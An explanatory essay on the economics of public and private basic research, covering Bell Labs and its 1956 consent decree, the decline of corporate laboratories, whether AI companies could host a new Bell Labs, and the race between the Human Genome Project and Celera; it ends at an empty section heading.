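# Private and public basic research, and whether artificial general intelligence will be built in company laboratories

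## What basic research is and why states and companies pay for it

Basic research is work done to gain new knowledge without a particular application in view. Governments fund much of it, and universities carry out much of it. Many products that companies sell today, from drugs to computers, build on results from publicly funded laboratories. Artificial intelligence also began largely with publicly funded research, but companies now build almost all of the leading AI models, and they are prominent among the builders of quantum computers. Whether company laboratories will build the most ambitious machines in both fields depends partly on technology and partly on money and incentives, whose role in research economists have studied since the 1950s.

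Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build one.

A quantum computer stores information in quantum systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 that an ordinary bit cannot. For some problems, such as simulating molecules, this can save an enormous number of steps. A quantum computer is "utility-scale" once its results are worth more than it costs to run.

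### Three kinds of research, and who pays for them

A hearing charter from the US House Science Committee uses the usual distinction between basic research, which seeks new knowledge with no specific application in mind, and applied research, which addresses a more specific problem or need. Statisticians add a third category, experimental development, which covers work on making and improving products and processes. Asking why certain metals withstand heat is basic research, looking for an alloy that will survive inside a jet engine is applied research, and building and testing the engine is development.

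The United States spent an estimated $993 billion on research and development in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. About $145 billion went to basic research, $180 billion to applied research and $668 billion to development. Basic research made up about 15% of the total, up from 9% in 1953.

Companies funded 75% of all research and development in the United States in 2024 and performed 77% of it, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). In basic research, the federal government was the largest funder, with 40%, and universities and colleges were the largest performers, with 48%. Business came second in both, with 34% of the funding and 32% of the work. Federal funding for basic research came to $58.8 billion, according to *Washington Update*, the newsletter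 of FASEB, a federation of American biological societies. Business funding works out at about $49 billion.

The business share rose from 21% in 2012 to 35% in 2023, while the federal share fell from 52% to 41%, according to the National Science Foundation's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*. In current dollars, total spending on basic research rose from $74 billion to $138 billion over those years. Federal funding still grew by nearly half, from about $38 billion to about $57 billion, but business funding roughly tripled, from about $16 billion to about $48 billion.

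Some companies changed how they reported their spending in 2023 and dropped items that did not count as research and development, so the latest figures are not fully comparable with earlier ones. That change lowered the totals, so it probably doesn't explain the rise. More importantly, basic research made up only 6% of what American businesses spent on research and development in 2023. Business now pays for a third of the country's basic research because its total research and development budget is so large.

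### Four questions inside one

Asking whether research is private or public combines at least four questions: who paid for the work, who did it, who owned the results, and who could inspect it or stop it. Research is often private in some of these respects and public in others.

Universities are the clearest example of one sector performing research that another pays for. The federal government funds 52% of the research and development that universities perform, according to the National Science Board. Businesses, by contrast, spend 99% of their research and development money within the business sector.

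The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave American universities the right to patent and sell discoveries they had made with government money, so a firm can end up with exclusive rights to a discovery that the public paid for and academics made. Patents granted to university scientists rose from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998, according to a count cited in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008).

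The power to inspect or stop is the easiest of the four to overlook. Military aircraft are a good example, which the economist Charles Hitch described in a comment printed with Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps would announce a competition, and companies built prototypes with their own money. The winner got a production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, companies competed with drawings, and the government then paid the winner's development costs. Private firms still built the aircraft, but because the winner no longer had a rival, the Air Force had to supervise the work far more closely than a private customer would.

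### Why firms underinvest

The standard economic case for public funding goes back to Richard Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. To illustrate his argument, suppose a project costs $10 million and produces knowledge worth $34 million, of which the firm that pays can capture $4 million. Society would gain $24 million from the project, but the firm would lose $6 million, so it does not fund it. Economists call the $30 million that would go to other people a spillover.

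Nelson thought spillovers would be especially large in basic research because its results are often useful in several fields, and people can rarely predict which ones. Nylon came out of open-ended research on long molecules at the chemical company DuPont and was used in textiles, cars and military equipment. A company in only one of those industries would have had to leave most of the benefit to others or find buyers for it.

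Kenneth Arrow analyzed the argument three years later. He treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell.

Research is risky, and nobody will insure it, because a researcher who gets paid whether or not the project works has less reason to make it work. A large corporation with many small projects can insure itself, but Arrow considers this an imperfect solution.

Whoever makes a discovery also has trouble charging everyone who uses it. Arrow imagines that elaborate tests reveal a metal's resistance to high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal at high heat uses the finding, and so does an inventor who gets from it the idea of testing chemically related metals. A patent law that made all of them pay the right amount would be hopelessly complicated. Selling the information directly is no easier, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it,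 and by then they have it without paying.

Even if patents worked perfectly, society would still lose out. Passing on a finding costs almost nothing, so society benefits most when everyone can use it for free. Any price that rewards the finder will keep some users away.

These problems are worst for basic research, because its output serves only as an input to further research. Such an input is hard to charge for, and its value is even harder to estimate. Arrow concluded that a market economy would invest too little in research, and that the shortfall would be greatest in the most basic kind. He wanted the government, or "some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", to make up the difference.

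This is a good argument for public money but a much weaker one for public laboratories, because a government could pay a company to do basic research and require it to publish. But Nelson wrote in 1959 that universities and public laboratories habitually make their findings fully public, while business laboratories do not. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written but admitted some mistakes. He had assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic science, and the courts proved him wrong. He had also come to think it lopsided to explain universities only as a remedy for what markets do badly, without considering what universities themselves do well.

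A few people reject the case for public funding outright. The premise of Terence Kealey's 1996 book *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* is that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes him as widely but selectively read. Still, the argument from spillovers is incomplete. On its own, it implies that companies would do hardly any basic research, but they pay for a third of it.

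### Why some firms do it anyway

Market position also affects a firm's incentive to fund basic research. A firm that sells to nearly all the customers who could benefit from a discovery loses little to spillovers, because hardly anyone else could profit from it. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, is the classic case. A firm active in many industries has a similar advantage, since it is more likely to have a use for whatever it discovers.

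Arrow doubted that monopoly helps research on balance. If a monopolist earns $10 million a year and could earn $15 million with a cheaper process, the process is worth only $5 million a year to him. If the cost saving is large enough, an outside inventor who licenses the same process to a competitive industry can collect $15 million a year, all of it a gain because the inventor had no earlier profits to replace. A secure market position therefore makes it easier to keep the gains from research but less urgent to seek them. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

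Firms also do research to understand other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms spend on research and development both to produce innovations and to learn from competitors and from university and government laboratories. Their *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) names this ability to learn and defines it as the ability to recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. A company needs chemists, for example, to benefit from research published in a chemistry journal.

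In Nelson and Arrow, knowledge that leaks out is a reason for firms to do less research. But if a firm needs its own researchers to pick up what leaks from elsewhere, more leakage can also be a reason to do more. Cohen and Levinthal show that spillovers within an industry may raise total research spending, though this isn't certain because each firm's own findings still leak to its rivals.

The last reason companies pay for basic research is that it helps them hire scientists. Many scientists want to choose their own problems and publish what they find, and they will accept lower pay to do so. Aghion and colleagues rely on evidence from the economist Scott Stern, who in 2004 studied new biology PhDs with several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, so differences in ability between scientists could not explain the differences in pay. Jobs that offered some freedom of research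 or encouraged publication paid roughly 20–30% less. A company that lets its scientists publish can therefore hire them for less, or hire people who would otherwise have stayed at a university, but its competitors can read the papers too.

### Freedom and direction in a chain of stages

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein asked why basic research should happen in universities rather than in subsidised companies, and they built their theory around this taste for freedom. Universities have a role in their model even though it leaves out spillovers and lets an owner sell an idea with full legal protection at any point.

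In the model, a line of research starts from an idea and passes through a fixed number of stages. The result is a product worth V if every stage succeeds, and worth nothing otherwise.

At each stage a scientist can work on the practical task, which moves the line forward with probability p, or on something else, which does not move it forward. She prefers the practical task with probability α, but nobody knows which she will prefer until she has studied the idea. She wants extra pay of z to do the task she likes less.

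A university promises to let the scientist choose her task, so she will work for R, the wage she could earn in another occupation, and the line moves forward with probability αp. A company cannot credibly promise this, because once she has started, the owner gains by ordering her onto the practical task. She expects this and asks for R + (1 − α)z. In return, the company raises the probability of moving the line forward to p.

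Now write W for the value of reaching the next stage. The expected gain from hiring one scientist is:

- in a company, pW − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university, αpW − R

The difference between them is (1 − α)(pW − z), so the company does better exactly when pW, the expected payoff from the practical task, exceeds z, the scientist's dislike of being told to do it.

The paper illustrates the idea with a drug that takes ten stages to develop and is worth $10 billion at the end. After a successful first stage there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed too, so success at the first stage is worth about $10 million. An academic scientist costs $100,000 a year and a company scientist costs $200,000. The formulas need two more numbers. Let a single scientist have a 4% chance of completing a stage, and let scientists prefer the practical task 80% of the time. (This makes z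 equal to $500,000, since a fifth of z has to account for the $100,000 gap in pay.)

| Stage | Value of success | Gain from one company scientist | Gain from one university scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Last | $10 billion | $399.8 million | $319.9 million |

At the first stage, the university's cheaper scientist is the better choice, even though she strays from the project one time in five. At the last stage, salaries are negligible compared with the expected loss of $80 million from a one-in-five chance of straying. The university's advantage at the first stage grows if both sides can hire teams whose members succeed or fail independently. The university would then do best to hire 29 scientists, and the company about 17.

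The result depends heavily on the pay gap. Stern found a gap of about 25%, while the drug example assumes 100%. At 25%, the company salary is $125,000, and the company wins even at the first stage, by $275,000 to $220,000. The university then keeps its advantage only where success is worth less than about $3 million. Aghion and colleagues recognize the problem and reasonably reply that Stern could observe only people who were willing to consider both kinds of job. Some scientists would not join a company at any salary, so only a university can hire them. Companies also have to pay supervisors to direct the research, which the simple version of the model leaves out.

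Other results are more robust. Moving a line of research from a company back to a university is never worthwhile, even if the chance of success varies from stage to stage. If a stage's chance of success is low enough to suit a university, it also lowers the value of every earlier stage, so those stages suit a university too. A long enough line of research will never start if companies have to do all of it, because the chance of reaching the end shrinks towards zero as stages are added, while a company still has to pay the first salaries.

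An idea can therefore go private too early. In one eight-stage example from the paper, the best arrangement keeps the first three stages in a university and gives the chain a 7.8% chance of success. If a company buys the idea after the first stage, as soon as it can make any profit on it, the chance falls to 4.4%. The company's scientists are expensive, so it hires only about two for the second stage.

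Selling an idea to a company early does more damage when the side project a scientist would prefer might open a new field. Suppose a patented idea could lead to one project two stages from market and to a more valuable one five stages away. At company salaries the distant project may lose money, in which case the company would assign everyone to the nearer one. Academics free to choose would make some progress on both. The evidence for this part of the argument is thin. The paper cites a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, only one of which ever changed its core line of business, and acknowledges that this is hardly a sharp test. Aghion and Dewatripont, with three new co-authors including Stern, later applied the model to mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, predicting that company researchers concentrate on late-stage projects that end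 in patents.

Real companies are less strict than the one in the model. 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on research of their own choosing. The model can account for this if supervision takes effort, because the owner will then not always bother with it. But as the payoff gets closer, she has more to gain from ending the scientists' freedom, so she will supervise them more, and they know it.

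All of this assumes that a line of research has distinct early and late stages and makes money only at the end. That is a fair approximation in drug development, but it can be badly wrong elsewhere. Nelson stopped believing in a clean division after studying the transistor, a working device whose unexpected behaviour led physicists to re-examine their theory. He came to think that most modern science, including most university science, is in fields that aim at practical problems from the start, and he counted computer science among them. The link is even closer in AI, where researchers may learn something general from the same model that the company sells. Such research has no obvious point at which a university should hand it over, and a company doing it can start earning money long before the last stage.

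## Bell Labs and basic research inside a regulated monopoly

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. Its scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell, worked out the mathematical theory of information and started radio astronomy. People who want companies to do more basic research often cite it as the model, and some expect AI companies to build its successor. But AT&T was unusual because it had few competitors, regulators controlled its prices, and in 1956 the government made it license its patents for free.

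### How telephone bills paid for physics

According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones in 1956. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for its technology. Together these companies made up the Bell System.

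Regulators limited the Bell System's profits through rate-of-return regulation, which lets a monopoly charge enough to cover its costs plus a fair return on its invested capital. If AT&T had cut $10 million from its research budget, regulators could have responded by ordering lower telephone rates, whereas an ordinary firm would have kept the savings as profit. Extra research likewise cost shareholders little as long as regulators accepted it as a cost of running the network, so Americans in effect paid for Bell Labs through a small charge on their telephone bills.

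This money was steady and grew with the network. AT&T's revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1950 to $11 billion in 1965, and Bell Labs' staff grew from 6,000 to 15,000. The government was also an important customer. Bell Labs worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War and afterwards ran Sandia National Laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons.

AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, when nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones. Its first head of research, Harold Arnold, wanted to cover chemistry, magnetism, acoustics, mathematics, and even physiology and meteorology. The Bell System was so large that some part of it would probably have a use for whatever the scientists found. Still, a federal investigation in 1934 reported that Bell was using fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

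### The transistor

A transistor is a small semiconductor device that can amplify an electric current or switch it on and off. Telephone networks need to do both, and in the 1940s they relied on vacuum tubes and mechanical relays, which were bulky and wore out. Bell Labs produced the first transistor in 1947 and announced it the following summer. Its inventors, John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956.

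In January 1949, about six months after the announcement, the US government sued AT&T for monopolizing the market in telephone equipment. AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging a lot for the transistor, so they offered licences to everyone on the same terms. They also taught other companies how to make it. In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies came to a nine-day symposium that included a tour of Western Electric's transistor factory. Thirty companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance towards future royalties. The royalty was 5% of the transistor's selling price at first and 2% from 1953.

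Some scientists also left Bell Labs. Gordon Teal joined Texas Instruments, then a small company, in 1953, and Shockley left to start his own semiconductor firm in California. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the antitrust suit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to get started.

AT&T may have had reasons besides the suit for its generosity. Jack Morton, who led the work on producing transistors in quantity, wanted to share the technology so that Bell could benefit from other companies' improvements.

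Watzinger and colleagues estimate that licensing raised other companies' citations of the transistor team's patents by 52%. The increase began in 1953 and grew little when the licences became free, which suggests access to the technology mattered more than the price. The size of the effect is uncertain because hardly any other invention of the time is a fair comparison for the transistor.

### The 1956 settlement

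The government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which depended on Bell Labs, lobbied against the breakup, and the Secretary of Defense wrote that it would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In January 1956 the government and AT&T agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all its existing patents for free, license later ones for a reasonable fee, and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

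The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. About 58% of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell sold nothing.

Watzinger and colleagues estimated the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. An inventor who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it even when the licence was free, so citations give a rough measure of the inventions that followed. They compared 4,533 patents that Bell had received before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners. They matched each Bell patent to patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1949.

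The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, the year AT&T proposed settling through compulsory licensing. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the decree. The effect is small in absolute terms. Every hundred Bell patents received 13.5 citations a year instead of 11.5, or about 940 extra citations over six years across all 7,820 patents.

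Most of the increase came from individual inventors and young, small companies, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which the decree excluded because they already had licensing agreements with Bell, did not cite its patents any more than before. This is good evidence that the decree caused the increase, since a general surge of interest in Bell's fields should have affected those three companies too.

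Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications, the industry at issue in the lawsuit. A competitor could now use Bell's patents to build a telephone, but Bell's operating companies bought only from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to the network. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in the published version of the paper.

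The evidence is weaker for the 2017 version's wider claim that the decree raised American innovation as a whole. Patenting by other companies grew about 25% more than expected in the narrow fields where the decree freed a Bell patent. But that growth began in 1953, two years before citations to Bell's patents started to rise, so something else probably contributed.

The decree seems to have done Bell Labs little harm, though it should have damaged the laboratory if companies need exclusive rights to make research worthwhile. Bell built on its own patents slightly less often, but the drop was less than a third of the increase elsewhere, and the laboratory kept growing. Its research did shift towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. Watzinger and colleagues attribute Bell's mild reaction mainly to rate-of-return regulation and say it would be surprising if other companies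 responded in the same way. A company that needs its patents to recover its research costs would have had much more to lose.

### The decline of the corporate laboratory

The government sued again in 1974 with much the same complaint. This time it won the break-up it wanted, which took effect in 1984. The local telephone companies became independent, while AT&T kept Bell Labs but now had to compete for customers. In 1996 AT&T placed Bell Labs in a new equipment company, Lucent. The physics department eventually shrank to four scientists, according to the blog essay *The Next Bell Labs*.

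The break-up may not explain all of this, since laboratories also shrank at companies that were never broken up. Xerox turned its Palo Alto laboratory, which had invented the graphical user interface, into a separate company in 2002. In the 1960s, DuPont's researchers published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined, but the company closed its central laboratory in 2016.

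In *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi measured the trend using 452,297 scientific papers from 4,068 publicly traded American companies. Between 1980 and 2006, companies in a wide range of industries moved away from science, with biotechnology a possible exception. High-quality papers declined the most. Part of the overall decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, but firms with established research programs also cut back sharply.

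Arora and colleagues think it more likely that research had become less profitable than that companies had become more secretive, though they cannot rule out the second explanation. Investors and firms buying other companies came to value a company's scientific publications less, but they valued patents as much as before. Science was still useful to companies, since new inventions drew on it as much as ever, but they were less willing to produce it themselves.

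One possible reason is that companies could get the results elsewhere. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that inventions from universities and public research institutes replace companies' own inventions and reduce their demand for internal research, but that university-trained people help companies innovate. Public money can therefore replace some private research as well as support it.

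### When rivals use the results

Another possible reason is the spillover problem that Nelson and Arrow described. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) tested it in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, using data on 800,000 papers and 3,807 American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 2015. They counted a patent's citation of a company's paper as internal use if the patent was the company's own and as a spillover if it was a competitor's, with more weight for competitors selling similar products.

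Companies whose own patents used their science went on to publish more, and companies whose rivals used it published less. For an average company, which published 19 papers a year, one extra citation from its own patents was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year, and one from a rival with about 0.2 fewer. Companies also had higher stock market values when they used their own research and lower values when their rivals used it.

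A promising new field can hide this effect because it leads a company to do more research and its rivals to file more patents. Arora and colleagues therefore used changes in state and federal research tax credits, which affect how much rivals invent but not how promising a field is. With this method, a 10% increase in citations from rivals was associated with about 1.4% fewer papers, roughly twice the effect in the simple comparison. The researchers still don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

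Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, compared IBM's work on superconductors with Xerox's on photocopying. Two physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory discovered high-temperature superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors did. Within weeks, groups in Alabama, in Houston and at Bell Labs had made further important discoveries. If the field had become profitable, IBM would have had to share the proceeds with everyone who held an essential patent. Xerox, by contrast, had been almost alone in working on photocopying when it brought the technology to market in 1950, and it could patent a whole range of related techniques.

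The number of papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60% over the period. Patents became 350% more likely to cite a rival's research, a sign of spillovers, and 150% more likely to cite the company's own. Arora and colleagues calculate that these changes in citations could account for up to 40% of the fall in publications.

That figure looks too high, because they multiply a 350% increase by an effect they estimated for small changes. A 350% increase means 4.5 times as many citations, and compounding their estimate over that change gives a drop of about 20% in papers. Greater internal use offsets part of this, leaving a drop of about 13%, compared with an actual fall of 60%. Spillovers to rivals probably matter, but most of the decline must have other causes.

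The decline may also have ended. Research fell from over 31% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to about 20% in 2008, but its share then stopped falling, and business funding for basic research has grown since 2012. These studies' data largely exclude that growth because they end in 2006 and 2015.

### Could an AI company be the next Bell Labs?

*The Next Bell Labs* proposes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the most plausible hosts for a new laboratory like Bell Labs. They have a great deal of money, skilled researchers and more computing power than almost anyone else. AI is also useful in nearly every science, so it could justify research in many fields, as the telephone once justified work on everything from metals to hearing. The essay compares the companies' control of computing power and talent to AT&T's monopoly.

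| | Bell Labs before the break-up | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Telephone customers with little choice of supplier, and the military | Customers and investors, and at Google also its older businesses |
| Prices | Regulators set them to cover costs | Companies set them in competition with one another |
| Freedom to explore | Broad, within anything that might help communications | Broad in subject, but under pressure to deliver products |
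| Patents | Free to almost everyone from 1956 | No comparable order |
| Other markets | Closed to AT&T from 1956 | Open |

Today's AI companies resemble Bell Labs least in how they are funded. AT&T paid for research out of what economists call rents, the profits a company earns because others cannot easily compete with it. Google has similar profits, and the essay puts its parent company's free cash flow at more than $70 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors, who can lose patience. The essay acknowledges this problem and suggests reserving 15% of the computing time in a designated budget for open-ended research. Bell Labs had less need for such a rule because regulation protected its budget.

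Competition matters even more, because AI companies sell similar products to the same customers and a published discovery can help a rival within months. Arora and colleagues would expect companies in this situation to do less research that others can use.

A decree like the one of 1956 would also be harder to write for AI. A patent already describes an invention publicly, so the government only had to remove the fee. Much of an AI model's value is in its trained parameters and in unpublished know-how, which a company would have to hand over. Even then, newcomers might not benefit, because free licensing under the 1956 decree helped them only in markets where Bell did not compete, and a company that sells general-purpose AI can compete almost anywhere.

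Investors have also begun to fund separate science companies, many of them with Bell Labs in mind. Quartz lists several from late 2025:

- Episteme, a research organization in San Francisco, has backing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son.
- Periodic Labs raised more than $300 million to build AI systems that run physical experiments, and hired over 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google.
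- Profluent, which uses AI to design proteins and gene-editing tools, raised $106 million in a round led by Jeff Bezos.

Their backers hope that AI will shorten decades of research to months or years, which would attract investors who couldn't wait that long for results. Quartz finds little evidence so far that AI can speed up research that much. If it can't, these companies will have to find new investors or turn to products that sell sooner, because unlike Bell Labs, they have no telephone customers to cover their costs.

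## The race between a public project and a company to sequence the human genome

The human genome is the complete set of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters long, and sequencing it means working out their order. Two groups did this at almost the same time. Governments and a British charity paid for the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990 and gave its results away. Celera, a company, started sequencing in 1999 and sold access to its results. Because both worked on the same genes, economists could later compare genes that were public from the start with genes that Celera had controlled for a year or two.

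### Two ways to read a genome

Scientists sequence a genome by reading short fragments, because no machine can read a whole chromosome from end to end. A computer then joins the fragments where their ends overlap, which *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares to solving a jigsaw puzzle. This is hard because much of the genome is repetitive, so many fragments look alike.

The public project first cut the genome into large fragments of about 150,000 letters and copied them inside bacteria, as *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* describes. It worked out where each fragment belonged in the genome before sequencing it in smaller pieces. About 20,000 large fragments would cover the genome once, so the project had to assemble thousands of fragments separately. Celera skipped the mapping, broke up the whole genome at once and assembled all the pieces together.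 This method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, was faster but made it easier to put a repeated stretch in the wrong place. To reduce that risk, Celera read both ends of fragments of known length, so it knew how far apart the two readings should lie.

The public project originally planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter formed Celera and promised to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Both groups published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued until April 2003, when it declared the genome complete with about 8% still missing.

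The public project's cost is usually given as $3 billion, and Celera's as about $300 million. This comparison makes Celera look more efficient than it was, because the $3 billion paid for thirteen years of work that included maps, better sequencing technology and the genomes of five other organisms. Celera could also use everything the public project had released.

### How much of Celera's genome was public

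Celera's 2001 draft combined its own data with the public project's, and the two sides disagreed about how much each had contributed. The dispute was about coverage, the average number of times sequencers read each letter. If fragments come from random places, sequencing at a coverage of *c* misses about e^(−c) of the genome. Celera's own data had 5.1-fold coverage, which would miss about 0.6% of the letters.

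The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* puts the public contribution at 7.5-fold coverage, or 60% of the combined total. Celera counted it as 2.9-fold, or 36%, because it had cut the public sequence into evenly spaced artificial fragments and counted those instead of the original readings.

The Sanger Institute had a stake in the argument because it was part of the public project, but its objection is sound. Random fragments with 2.9-fold coverage would miss about 5.5% of the letters. Celera's artificial fragments overlapped perfectly and covered the public sequence without gaps, so they were much more useful than 2.9-fold coverage suggests.

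Celera also assembled a genome later in 2001 without the public project's main data. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail et al., 2004) describes how the company used 27 million of its own reads, with 5.3-fold coverage. The only other input was a set of short sequences from the ends of large cloned fragments. Unlike the draft that made Celera famous, this assembly shows that the company could produce one mostly by itself.

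### Daily release and paid access

In February 1996, two years before Celera was founded, about 50 scientists and administrators from five countries met in Bermuda to coordinate the public project. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw data online immediately and pledged not to seek patents. Under these Bermuda Principles, laboratories had to release new sequences within 24 hours, whereas an earlier American policy had allowed six months.

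*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of releasing data daily to biologists studying a nematode worm. They had long shared unpublished data to catch errors and coordinate their work, and two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, argued for doing the same with human DNA. Supporters also hoped that daily release would stop gene patents from obstructing research.

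Some of the project's scientists worried that the rule would lead them to release poor data or lose credit for their work, and Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own policies on publicly funded research. The pledge not to seek patents was also in tension with the Bayh-Dole Act. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded 90% of the project's human sequencing, so laboratories that wanted to stay in the project had to accept their terms.

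Venter planned to release Celera's data every three months. When the public project objected, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports. But most of the data came out with the 2001 draft, under a contract. Academics could view the sequence online or order a free DVD if they agreed not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to turn the data into a product also had to negotiate a licence.

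Celera's customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up anyway because they did not want to wait. Nobody outside Celera could force it to open its database sooner, but the public project could end Celera's exclusive control of a gene by sequencing that gene again.

### What happened to Celera's genes

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how Celera's terms affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 appeared in Celera's 2001 draft before the public data. She compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001.

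She counted the scientific papers connecting each gene to a trait or disease, and recorded whether a medical database listed such a connection and how certain it was. She also checked whether any laboratory offered a genetic test that used the gene. Tests help check the other results because companies may do research without publishing it, but they have to advertise a test to sell it.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated loss after adjustment, relative to the average gene |
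|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12–15% |
| Any known link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 28–35% |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Used in a genetic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

The unadjusted gaps exaggerate the effect because the public project had deliberately targeted some medically important genes, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with genes that were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had published about each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000. In some estimates she also adjusted for the gene's position in the genome. The last column of the table shows her adjusted estimates divided by the average for all genes.

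She summarizes the losses as 20–30%, which fits the results for genetic tests but is too high for papers. The unadjusted gaps would mean about 1,400 missing papers and 40 missing tests, but her adjusted estimates reduce the losses to roughly 450–550 papers and just over 20 tests.

The number of past papers about a gene is an imperfect measure of its promise, so Williams also followed individual genes over time. When a gene became public, the number of papers about it rose and stayed higher. The papers did not appear in a sudden burst, as they would have if researchers had finished their work earlier and waited to publish until Celera's control ended.

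Her most convincing comparison is between Celera's genes only. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier papers do not predict which genes came first. Scientists soon published about both groups at similar rates, but knowledge of the later group remained about a year behind through 2009, as if the extra year of Celera's control had permanently set research back by a year. However, the two groups are small, and the gap is statistically clear in only some years.

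The database held back academic research even though it was open to academics. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data even with her own graduate students. Others hoped to develop a product one day and would then have needed a licence.

Companies had a different problem, which was deciding when to ask Celera for a licence. If Pfizer developed a test using one of Celera's genes before asking, Celera could demand much of the profit, since Pfizer would already have spent the money. If Pfizer asked earlier, it would have to reveal its idea to a company that was developing genetic products itself. This is a version of Arrow's problem with selling information, except that the buyer of the licence, rather than the seller, has to reveal the secret.

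Some of the lost research probably moved to other genes, which would make the total loss smaller. The benefits of Celera's entry may also have outweighed the harm from its terms. If competition brought the public sequence forward by even a year, that helped research on thousands of genes Celera never controlled. Many observers credit Celera with speeding up the public project, but Williams did not try to measure this effect. Her results suggest that a government could have done better by paying Celera a lump sum for its data and releasing everything at once.

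### Why gene patents had less effect

Celera's control came mainly from contracts. It also applied for gene patents, but most of the applications failed. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products.

Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Patented genes had attracted more interest even before they were patented, which would have made a simple comparison misleading, so the two also used differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant more applications than others, and which one handles an application is largely a matter of luck. Both methods gave the same answer.

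This can be true even if Celera's contracts did damage. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights, but it also makes the gene's sequence public. Scientists can read it without signing anything, and many academics ignore patents because owners rarely sue them. But Celera's contract applied to everyone who used its data. Williams also cites surveys that found that restricted access to materials and data affects which projects biomedical researchers choose.

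Publication is probably only part of the explanation. Anyone could already read Bell's patents, yet inventors built on them more once the 1956 decree made them free to use. Those inventors were mostly making products to sell, and a manufacturer cannot ignore a patent as easily as a university scientist can. Individual patents can also do harm even when the average effect is near zero. The best-known dispute was over Myriad Genetics' patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. The Supreme Court struck down some of those patents in 2013.

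### Cheaper mice and new research

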